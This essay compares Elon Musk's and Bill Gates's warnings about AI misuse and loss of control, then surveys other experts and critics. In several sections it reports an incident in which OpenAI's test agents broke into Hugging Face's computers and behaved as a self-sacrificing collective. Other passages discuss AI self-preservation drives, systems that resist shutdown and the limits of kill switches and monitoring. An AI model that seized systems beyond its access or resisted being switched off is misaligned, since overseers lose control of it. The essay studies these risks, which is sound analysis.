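Members of the public who fear AI misuse tend to fear losing control of AI too. Elon Musk and Bill Gates have also expressed both concerns, though commentators often associate each man with only one. In recent statements, Musk, who leads Tesla and SpaceX, has mainly warned that AI will turn on humanity, while Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, has mainly warned about terrorists and criminals using it. But Gates at first shared Musk's concern, and Musk co-founded OpenAI partly to prevent a few owners from controlling AI. In August 2026, Gates also said he was no longer convinced that loss of control was a distant problem.

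### Musk's warnings, 2014 to 2026

On 3 August 2014, Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than people, and wrote on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprints that post and another from the same day, in which Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought it increasingly probable that they were. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. Musk evidently feared that people would have the same role in creating intelligent machines, and he didn't mention anyone who meant harm.

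That October, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked Musk whether he planned to enter the field. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he guessed that AI was "our biggest existential threat" and compared its developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon he summons. This describes loss of control almost exactly, since the man means no harm but is overconfident, and his safeguards fail against something stronger than he is. To address this danger, Musk wanted regulators, perhaps international ones, to make sure that people didn't do "something very foolish".

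Musk addressed a different danger in December 2015, when he and Sam Altman became co-chairs of OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes its founding statement, which said AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Elektor's *OpenAI* (2015) explained the worry that if only a few people controlled human-level AI, they would have great power over everybody else. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that "we want AI to be widespread", in an interview excerpted by the Future of Life Institute. This is mainly a fear of misuse, because the danger comes from the people who own the AI.

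Musk has also given a reason for founding OpenAI that concerns control. In later interviews he recalled wanting a counterweight to Google, whose co-founder Larry Page, he said, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. Fear of misuse and fear of losing control therefore both seem to have motivated OpenAI's founding.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected within days that the remedy for one fear could make the other worse. In Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he imagined elites who try to stop any one country from monopolising atomic weapons by sending every household instructions for building one. Any mistake in building the device makes it blow up half the planet, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

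Sharing a technology weakens a would-be tyrant, because everyone else has it too. It also puts the technology in the hands of more people who could make a fatal mistake or who would like to kill their neighbours. The word "safely" in OpenAI's statement left its founders room to withhold something dangerous, which Alexander's parable doesn't account for. His objection is still strong against Musk in particular, because having more people summon the demon doesn't help if nobody can control it.

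In July 2017 Musk told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation and that governments should regulate it before a disaster happened. That September he wrote on Twitter that competition between countries for superiority in AI would be the most likely cause of a third world war. This is closest to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a structural danger, since each country may only be trying not to fall behind. Musk added that an AI system rather than a national leader might start the war, if it decided that a pre-emptive strike was the most likely way to win.

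In March 2023 Musk and many AI scientists signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. They asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They raised concerns about propaganda and job losses, and asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation.

Musk has since put the chance that AI kills all humans at 10–20%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* When he gave that range at a conference in March 2024, he added that the probable benefits outweighed the risk. He offered no calculation, so the range is best read as a rough statement of how worried he is. He testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026 that he feared a "Terminator outcome" in which AI went rogue and killed everyone.

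Musk supported slower development that September by posting "Dario is right" about an hour after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei had warned of loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Musk was therefore endorsing a warning about both fears, but he didn't say which part had persuaded him.

For twelve years Musk has fairly consistently emphasized loss of control, and the worst outcome he describes is usually that machines destroy or replace humanity. His remedies have changed much more, from regulation to wide distribution of AI, back to regulation, and then to a pause. When he does blame people, they are usually careless developers, powerful owners or rival states, and rarely terrorists or fraudsters.

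### Gates's warnings, 2015 to 2026

Answering questions on Reddit in January 2015, Gates said he was concerned about superintelligence. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be a good thing, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He said he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

By March 2023 Gates was raising both fears. His essay that month, *The Age of AI has Begun*, was very enthusiastic about the technology. It also listed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Musk had recommended in 2014, among three books that had shaped Gates's thinking. According to Rose Law Group's summary of the essay, he acknowledged both the risk that humans will misuse AI and the possibility of superintelligent AI. He asked what would happen if such a system's goals conflicted with humanity's interests, but he didn't think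 the breakthroughs of the previous few months had made the question more urgent. When asked about the pause letter soon afterwards, he told Reuters that getting one particular group to pause wouldn't solve the problem.

The essay Gates published in July 2023 was more reassuring. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'* quotes him as saying that the future of AI is neither as grim as some people think nor as rosy as others do. He limited the essay to risks that were already present or soon would be, such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and job losses. He left open what would happen if a "super AI" set its own goals, and whether people should build one. Fortune (2023) therefore overstated his position when it reported that he was dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity and take over the world.

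Gates then named the control problem as a main risk again. In a review of *The Coming Wave*, Mustafa Suleyman's book about AI and biotechnology, he described three main risks that he often raises in conversation. BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* lists them as economic disruption, the difficulty of keeping AI systems aligned with human values and interests, and bad actors.

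In his January 2026 letter "Optimism with Footnotes", reprinted in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026), Gates named only two of the three as the big challenges of the next decade: the use of AI by bad actors and disruption to the job market. He recalled his 2015 talk about how unprepared the world was for a pandemic. He now thought there was an even greater risk than a natural pandemic, that a non-government group would use open source AI tools to design a bioterrorism weapon.

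Gates left loss of control off the list of dangers in his January letter, but he limited that list to the next decade, so the omission doesn't show that he had stopped believing in the danger. He also wrote that there was no upper limit on how intelligent AI could become. In an interview that August, he told GeekWire that he used to expect loss of control to be a problem "many years from now", which would explain why he left it off the list.

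Gates changed his mind at least partly because he listened to specialists. He cited a podcast from 11 August in which Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, said that developers understand less of what happens inside their systems as the systems become more capable, and that sufficiently advanced models could end up working against their creators. Gates was struck that such experts were saying they might not be able to control these systems. AI's progress had also surprised him. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he said Anthropic's coding tool was now in a meaningful sense a better programmer than he was.

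Later that month Gates published a long essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026). He described three major risks: permanent job losses, more power to do harm, and damage to children's development and human relationships. Loss of control was only a small part of the second. In an abridged version, *Guest essay*, the text under the heading "AI will empower people (and perhaps AIs) to do more harm" is mostly about people. Gates predicted that criminals with little skill will be able to attack individuals, companies and governments, and that governments will find it easier to kill without involving a human in the decision. Near the end he noted that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". In a passage quoted by Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*, he went further and warned that more powerful models could begin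 to act against our interests "and we could lose control".

Some readers would have missed Gates's remarks about AI acting on its own. Gulf News' *Bill Gates warns AI could destroy jobs within a decade* summarised the second risk as AI giving new capabilities to bad actors. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio published long extracts as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026). It kept the heading that hinted at AI acting on its own but left out the sentences about it. Coverage like this may be one reason Gates has a reputation for worrying only about misuse.

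Gates was more explicit about control in interviews. Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) reports his view that risks involving cybersecurity, biology, human relationships and the control of AI were "all like flashing either yellow or red". In a 15 September interview with National Public Radio, published as *As AI execs worry publicly, Bill Gates would like a word* (2026), he listed five concerns: biosecurity, cybersecurity, jobs, psychological and social effects, and control. By control he meant that AI could be either "under control of bad people or out of human control". Because he uses the word for some kinds of misuse as well as for loss of control, how often he uses it is not a reliable measure of how much he fears either one.

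At the end of September, he considered misuse the "imminent risk" and thought it outweighed the longer-term risk of AI systems slipping out of human control (Osmonbekov, 2026, *'A billion deaths'*). He said on *Meet the Press* that AI was powerful enough to drive events that would cause a billion deaths. Two days later, he told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein that AI could already help a bioterrorist kill hundreds of millions.

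The gap between the two figures suggests that neither came from a precise calculation. The figures also describe what AI could help someone do, but not how likely anyone is to try it and succeed. A terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen must still produce it, keep it alive and spread it without being caught or infected. Gates argues that AI lets small groups do this when it once took the resources of a state. That would make an attack more likely, but the yearly chance could still be one in ten or one in ten thousand.

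### The statements side by side

The table classifies the main statements by whom or what each man blamed, the harm he described and the remedy he proposed.

| Date | Who | Culprit | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August and October 2014 | Musk | Careless developers and AI itself | Humanity destroyed or replaced | National and perhaps international regulation |
| January 2015 | Gates | Superintelligent AI, in a few decades | Not specified | None |
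| December 2015 | Musk | A few powerful owners | Power over everyone else | Spread AI widely |
| September 2017 | Musk | Rival states, or their AI systems | World war | None in the post |
| March 2023 | Musk | Laboratories racing each other | Loss of control, propaganda, job losses | Pause of at least six months |
| March 2023 | Gates | People who misuse AI, and perhaps a future superintelligence | Misuse, conflict with human interests | Governments and companies working together |
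| July 2023 | Gates | Mostly people | Deepfakes, cyberattacks, job losses | New laws, and AI tools for defence |
| January 2026 | Gates | Non-government groups, and market forces | Bioterrorism, job losses | More deliberate development and governance |
| 2026 trial | Musk | AI that goes rogue | Everyone's death | None reported |
| August 2026 | Gates | Criminals, governments, market forces, perhaps AI | Job losses, attacks, weaker relationships | New institutions, AI taxes, jobs reserved for humans |
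| September 2026 | Musk | Those in Amodei's statement | Those in Amodei's statement | Slower development |
| September 2026 | Gates | Bioterrorists first, uncontrolled AI later | Up to a billion deaths | Compulsory monitoring, some slowing down |

Gates's view of AI has changed more than Musk's. He went from fearing superintelligence to cautious optimism about managing AI, and then to alarm about nearly every aspect of it. In July 2023 he named nuclear weapons and cars as inventions that had frightened people at first. In September 2026 he said AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing".

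Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons twelve years before Gates did, but Musk was thinking of a superintelligence, while Gates was thinking of people using AI as a weapon. Someone who heard only the comparison could easily think they were giving the same warning.

### Do they really disagree?

Musk and Gates have both said that AI could escape human control, and much of the difference between them is about timing. Gates thinks bioterrorists will be a problem first, and in his September interviews he talked mostly about what governments should do now. He could be right about the order even if Musk is right that loss of control would be worse.

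In August, Gates told GeekWire that the industry was in the process of crossing every one of its old danger thresholds, including loss of control. In September, he called loss of control the longer-term danger. These statements are in some tension, but they are consistent if he thinks loss of control is closer than he once thought and still further off than bioterrorism.

Gates's argument about kill switches depends on the same judgement. Osmonbekov reports that Gates doesn't consider a kill switch sufficient, because AI can't yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down. A kill switch is designed for a system that has escaped human control, and would do little against someone who asks a chatbot still under control for help with a pathogen, copies the answer and logs off. To catch that person, the authorities would need records of how people use the model, which Gates wants governments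 to require.

The Hugging Face break-in counts against part of this reasoning, because AI agents arguably did seize another company's computers, at least for a while. The break-in doesn't weaken his case for keeping records, and records would also help investigators reconstruct what a runaway agent had done.

Musk and Gates disagree most sharply about which people to fear. In 2015 Musk worried about a few owners having too much power, and he proposed spreading AI widely. Gates worries most about groups that have little power now, and in January 2026 he named open source AI tools as the likely means of an attack. Both positions are less simple than this contrast suggests, since OpenAI's founders wanted to distribute AI only as far as was safe, and Gates also warns that AI will concentrate power where it already exists. But a government couldn't fully follow both men's advice, because publishing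 the most capable models would weaken a monopoly but also help a small group of bioterrorists.

As a partial answer, Gates told GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, including free ones, and should write the rules so that a company couldn't copy the model elsewhere and remove the monitoring. This is much harder for a free model than for a paid service. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can see every request, but people who download a model run it on their own machines and can remove the monitoring software. Legal penalties for doing so are unlikely to deter a bioterrorist. For the most dangerous abilities, Gates's proposal would probably mean not releasing the model at all.

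Musk and Gates have moved closer together on whether to slow AI development. In 2023 Musk signed the call for a pause, while Gates doubted it would help. In his August 2026 essay, Gates wrote that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, but didn't expect one because the geopolitical and economic incentives were too strong. In September he told NPR that some slowing down might be important.

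Musk's and Gates's best-known numbers don't show which danger is greater, because Musk's is a probability and Gates's is the size of a possible disaster. If Musk's 10–20% chance that AI will kill everyone were correct, the expected number of deaths among the roughly 8.3 billion people now alive would be 0.8 to 1.7 billion. That range includes Gates's billion, but his number doesn't account for how likely the disaster is. Comparing the two dangers would require the probability and size of each.

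### What they say and what they do

Critics can easily accuse Musk of warning about AI while building it. He incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the month the pause letter appeared. A six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, which had already built GPT-4. It would hardly have affected xAI, which had not yet trained its first model and could have used the time to catch up.

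When Musk launched xAI publicly that July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so he would try to build it in a good way. He thought an AI that was extremely curious about the universe would find humanity too interesting to destroy. His argument for building it himself is respectable, and anyone who runs an AI company while worrying about AI needs some version of it. His argument about curiosity is much weaker, since scientists find mice interesting and still sometimes harm them.

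Self-interest can't easily explain Musk's warnings, because he compared AI to a demon more than a year before he helped to found OpenAI and almost nine years before he started xAI. It more plausibly explains his remedies. He testified about a "Terminator outcome" in 2026 as part of his lawsuit against OpenAI, a direct competitor that he had accused of abandoning its non-profit purpose. He lost the case that May. In his September post supporting Amodei's call, he made no commitment, while Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees.

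xAI has also provided a vivid example of the danger that Musk talks about less. In January 2026 people were using Grok, its chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*, reports that Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, told the company to deal with the surge "urgently", and that xAI partly restricted the tool. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation within days.

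This was misuse by the definitions used here, since people asked for the images and Grok supplied them. Nobody had lost control of the system, and xAI could restrict it whenever it chose. Musk responded that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He was blaming bad actors, much as Gates does. That is fair but incomplete, because a company that releases an image generator can expect some people to use it this way. Gates also wants developers to build in safeguards that make such use harder.

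Gates's interests are less direct. He left Microsoft's board in 2020, but Fortune reported in 2023 that he had worked with OpenAI since 2016 and that Microsoft had put $13 billion into it. Gulf News reports that in his August essay he acknowledged deep financial ties to the technology industry and said the profits from his investments would go to his foundation. Because these ties would give him a reason to play down the dangers of AI, they make his recent warnings somewhat more credible and his calmer essays of 2023 somewhat less so.

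Gates also promotes AI. On the day of the NPR interview, the Gates Foundation announced more than $1 billion to expand access to AI tools, and Gates talked about farmers in Asia and Africa who photograph their crops and get advice about disease. The foundation also helps to fund NPR, as the interviewer disclosed. Gates wants to speed up the good uses of AI and minimise the bad ones, and he expects it to do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors, teachers and farm advisers are scarce.

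This position is consistent but hard to carry out, because many good and bad uses depend on the same abilities. Gates wrote in his essay that a model that can find a security flaw for a company to fix can also find it for a criminal. The same is probably true of much of the biology that he hopes will produce new medicines. He relies on monitoring to catch criminals without giving up these abilities, so his optimism about health depends heavily on whether monitoring works.

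Gates's focus on biological threats also reflects his career. He had been warning about pandemics since at least 2015, long before chatbots could help anyone with biology, and his foundation works on infectious disease. He therefore knows more about the subject than most technology executives, but he may also think of biological threats more readily than other dangers.

Critics can also question Gates as a spokesman. A court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he was in charge, and his past association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein has damaged his reputation. Gates conceded to NPR that people could say he was "not the perfect messenger", although he wasn't sure who was. In the *New York Times* interview that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried, he argued that he understands the industry from the inside and no longer has a company's profits to protect.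 He also thought a warning might be more striking coming from someone who has spent his life promoting innovation.

Gates says that many people who run AI companies share his worries in private. He told GeekWire that all the ones he knows are worried, and that he knows "basically everybody but Elon". Gates meant only that he doesn't know Musk, who has expressed his own worries publicly since 2014.

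## Which danger do AI executives, scientists and their critics put first?

Gates said in August 2026 that the heads of AI companies he knew were all worried in private. By the end of November, several of them were saying so in public. Most name both misuse and loss of control, as Gates and Musk do, but some have put more weight on loss of control since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Other prominent people put hostile users first, and some think talk of extinction distracts from the harm companies already do.

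### Executives and scientists who name both

Dario Amodei separates loss of control from misuse most carefully, according to whether the AI obeys. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world. If these people had their own goals, they might try to take over, which Amodei calls an autonomy risk. If they followed instructions, like mercenaries, terrorists could use them for destruction or a dictator could use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they could put many others out of work or change society faster than it could cope.

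Amodei listed autonomy first among AI's risks in January 2026, but didn't say it was the greatest. Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development, both about control. One was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which could advance faster than people could understand them. The other was the Hugging Face break-in by a swarm of AI agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, even if it behaved no worse, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He still listed cyberattacks and bioterrorism among AI's risks, but they weren't what had changed his mind.

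Sam Altman's order of priorities changed more visibly. At a banking conference in July 2025, an audience member asked what kept him up at night. Altman named three "scary categories", according to the Federal Reserve's transcript, *Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). The first is a hostile user who gets superintelligence before anyone can defend against it, and uses it to design a bioweapon or take down the power grid. The second is an AI that won't let people turn it off. He said this concerned him less, though it would be very grave if it happened. The third is that people come to rely on systems they can't understand and society drifts in a strange direction, even though nobody intends harm and no AI resists human control.

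In September 2026 Altman named two catastrophes to avoid: humanity losing control of the future to AI, and extraordinary power in too few hands (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). He no longer listed an enemy with a bioweapon, which he had put first 14 months earlier. In November he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay that at least mentions hostile users. In a sentence quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, they write that shared safety standards should, among other things, minimise misuse by third parties.

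OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, which may well explain the new order. But Altman also seems to use "control" more broadly than before. He and Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, traces loss of control to a misaligned goal. A system whose goals match people's, but that nobody can follow or check, seems closer to Altman's third category of 2025, which is mostly systemic risk. So Altman may have become more worried about both dependence on AI and AI that rebels.

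In an interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis named as dangers both people who use AI for harmful ends and increasingly autonomous systems that people may struggle to control. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 he endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. That principle addresses only loss of control, not misuse, because a terrorist who directs an AI to design a pathogen is still in control of it.

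Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has also given both warnings. When he left Google in 2023, he said it was hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from using AI for bad things. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI* repeated the remark in August 2026. A month later, he described how humanity could end without any bad actor. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that AI systems mainly pursue whatever goal someone gives them, and may derive subgoals that give them a reason to get rid of people. For example, a system can finish almost any task more easily if nobody can switch it off. Systems with very different goals would therefore tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, an idea researchers call instrumental convergence.

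Egan (2026), in *Godfather of AI*, reports that Hinton doesn't expect people to keep control of such systems by outthinking them. He also expects many "nasty" cyberattacks, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a defender must succeed every time. That reasoning applies whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway agent. Mediafax's *Un laureat Nobel avertizează*, a Romanian account of an interview Hinton gave to *The Guardian* in November 2026, reports that he compared recent incidents with AI agents to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. He thinks something much worse, closer to Chernobyl, could come by 2027, such as an attack that shuts down power grids or freezes the financial system for a week. The account describes someone using AI for such an attack, but the earlier incidents involved AI agents, so he could have meant either misuse or loss of control.

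### Hostile users first

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, told the BBC in February 2025 that he feared North Korea, Iran or Russia might misuse AI. He also described an "Osama bin Laden" scenario, in which one evil person uses the technology to harm innocent people, perhaps with a biological weapon. This view is attractive because it doesn't depend on a theory about how AI will behave. Terrorists and hostile states already exist, and an obedient AI would be enough to help them.

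Schmidt doesn't dismiss loss of control. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he published with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang a month after the interview, discusses both dangers. Its main proposal is for rival states to deter one another from racing for dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

Security agencies also tend to put hostile users first, partly because their job is to watch for them. In a May 2025 forecast of cyber threats up to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to make intruders more effective. It thought fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027, because they would still need skilled people. OpenAI's agents arguably carried out such an attack in July 2026, but no adversary had ordered it, so an agency could have missed it even after judging every adversary correctly.

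### Loss of control first

Bengio also warns about malicious users, but he has put most of his effort into the control problem. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit laboratory trying to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals in the world. This design follows from his account of loss of control, since a system with no goals of its own can't have misaligned ones. It would do much less to prevent misuse, because an AI that only predicts which molecules are poisonous could still help a poisoner. LawZero would therefore have to restrict access.

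Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider human extinction the default outcome of building a superintelligence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) starts from the fact that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it. They argue that this produces drives nobody chose, which may look harmless until the system is capable enough to act on them in new ways. They expect a superintelligence with such drives to use the world's resources for its own purposes, killing people as a side effect. If they are right, it hardly matters whether a terrorist or a careful scientist builds it. They want an international ban on building one.

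Amodei does not accept this argument as a proof. In his January essay he accepted that training could produce AI that seeks power, but said that people who reason from general incentives underestimate how often tidy stories about AI turn out to be wrong. He thought arguments like Yudkowsky and Soares's depend on a model single-mindedly pursuing one goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found models to be psychologically complex, with many humanlike motives picked up from human writing. He considered misalignment a real risk, but not inevitable, or even probable from first principles.

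Amodei also complained that the least sensible voices had dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 and had treated AI risk in a quasi-religious way. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that some of these descriptions were straw men, and that Amodei was using "doomerism" as a slur to distance himself from people more worried than he was. This reply is partly fair, because the risk isn't necessarily low just because some people are shrill about it.

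Amodei's account of the Hugging Face incident also fits poorly with his January argument. He wrote in September that the agents had acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. That is much closer to the single-minded system he had said was not borne out in practice. The incident is some evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view, and it seems to have influenced Amodei too. But one incident can't show that such behaviour is inevitable, and people did stop the agents.

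### Critics of extinction talk

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports expert estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe ranging from effectively zero (Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist) to 99% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). LeCun thinks the answer is better design. When Hinton suggested in August 2025 that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his long-standing proposal to build systems that can only pursue the objectives people give them, within guardrails fixed in the architecture.

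Hinton and LeCun therefore agree that safety has to be part of the design, but LeCun's design isn't the one companies sell. He has long argued that large language models are a dead end, and his confidence in a different kind of system is little evidence that agents built on language models are safe. Those agents may be too limited to threaten humanity, as he could argue, but they were capable enough to break into another company.

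Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who co-wrote an influential 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, object to applying the word "risk" to machines. In their 2023 reply to the pause letter, they and their co-authors said that the harms of AI come from the acts of the people and corporations that deploy it. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat predictions of doom and of utopia as two forms of the same hype, because both exaggerate what the software can do. Although Gebru and Bender blame people, their main concerns would count here as systemic risk or poor reliability rather than misuse. An employer who buys biased hiring software, for example, may intend no harm.

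Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, make the most developed case against planning around superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change and careful where mistakes are costly. This would leave time to notice and fix problems. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would rely more on defences that act after the model has produced its output, such as email filters.

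The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for the first part of this argument. OpenAI was still testing the agents and nobody had deployed them, so customers' slow adoption of new technology offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that ordinary computer security would have offered protection, and the UN panel also said that basic security practices had been overlooked. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Amodei roughly over whether such security would still be enough for much more capable agents.

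### Why experts signed the pause letter

Signing a public warning about loss of control is weak evidence that someone fears it most. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), the MIT students Struckman and Kupiec asked early signatories of that spring's pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 of the signatories. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. A few shared the letter's focus on existential risk, but many more were preoccupied with problems that already existed. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter, and another, who was anonymous, hadn't read all of it.

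Their own fears varied. Vardi expected phishing emails to become more numerous and harder to spot. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, worried about fraudsters who clone a voice and pretend to have kidnapped its owner, and about people using AI to make poisons. Phillip Isola of MIT feared an arms race, and said he had become deeply uncomfortable with open-source release, which he had supported all his life. These fears all concern misuse or something close to it, but Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised the problem of control. He said a system may achieve exactly what you asked for in a way you didn't want at all.

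The letter's signatories shared a belief that companies were moving too fast. Developers who rush have less time to stop fraudsters and to find out what their systems will do, so people with opposite priorities could sign it. One signatory, James Koppel, thought the letter was meant to make that possible.

Struckman and Kupiec admit that their sample was very small and biased. About three quarters of the people they contacted did not respond, and those who disagreed with parts of the letter may have been more eager to explain themselves. The interviews also date from the spring of 2023, when AI agents could do little. Amodei thinks a pause made no sense then, because models weren't yet capable of the dangerous behaviour it would have given people time to study. Some signatories may be more worried about losing control of AI today.

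### Tools or agents?

Field's 2025 survey asked experts about the beliefs behind their worries, and 111 of the 1,090 people emailed, who worked on machine learning or AI safety, replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and the answers formed two patterns. Experts who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people exaggerate catastrophic risks and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Experts who expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

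Field calls these two distinct world views, but they could equally be the two ends of one scale. The same doubt applies to the surveys of the general public.

Experts disagree more about whether people can always turn AI off than about whether AI will develop drives for self-preservation. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that people can always turn AI off was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. Their averages on self-preservation were much closer, at 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36 respectively. So quite a few experts seem to expect AI to develop these drives and still think people could switch it off.

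However, very few safety researchers answered. All nine of their averages are multiples of one seventh, rounded to two decimal places, which suggests that there were only seven of them. Many had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship programme as Field.

Field also found that the least worried experts knew least about AI safety theory, and concluded that better explanations might help. But the causation could just as plausibly run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. Field's figures on knowledge are also inconsistent, since Field writes that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, while a table implies that 37% knew at least a little about it.

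None of the nine statements mentions misuse, so the 77% who agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks may include people who were thinking of terrorists. Someone who sees AI as a tool still has reason to worry about terrorists, because they could use an obedient tool to do harm. Altman held both views at the banking conference in 2025, where he said he was "very much in the tool camp" and ranked hostile users above loss of control. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who shared a panel with Hinton in August 2026, has a similar view. Egan reports that she objected to "fear-mongering" but called AI a double-edged sword that will do harm if people don't wield it properly.

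### Whom each framing blames

Describing AI as a tool in the wrong hands puts the blame on the user. The obvious remedy is to control access by checking customers, monitoring requests and not releasing the most dangerous models for anyone to download. If the danger is a system that nobody can control, its developers are to blame, and the remedy is to make them slow down until they can show that it is safe. Each remedy would also benefit some people.

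| Danger put first | Main culprit | Natural remedy | Who might benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Users with hostile aims | Restrict and monitor access | Companies that keep their models closed, and security agencies |
| Loss of control | Developers | Slow development and test before training | Today's leaders, if rivals must slow down too |
| Harm that AI already does | Companies that deploy it | Liability, labour and privacy law | People harmed, and developers who want no speed limit |

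Amodei (2026) links the two dangers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that both depend on what developers choose to do. Whether a criminal can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its makers train and inspect it. This is an unusual argument for the head of an AI company, because he gives up the defence that a company isn't responsible for what its customers do. The argument also implies that a careful company should be building AI, which is Anthropic's stated purpose.

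Mediafax reports that Hinton accused Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of putting money before safety. He wants regulators to treat AI models like medicines, requiring developers to show before release that the benefits outweigh the risks. In Las Vegas he said that companies investing in AI have a vested interest in telling people that it won't go rogue or cause mass unemployment.

Anthropic has spent years warning that people might misuse AI and that humans might lose control of it. Critics on the right have concluded that the company must stand to gain from exaggerating the danger.

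### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has led this attack. On a May 2025 podcast quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called loss of control and job loss legitimate worries but said Anthropic was hyping them beyond the evidence. That October, he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

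Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the officials or rules meant to restrain it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new major airline into the American market. In AI, the worry is mainly about fixed costs. If every developer had to pay $10 million a year for audits, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend all of it. The column argues for product liability instead, under which a company pays in proportion to the harm its products do, and criticizes Amodei for never mentioning it in his September essay.

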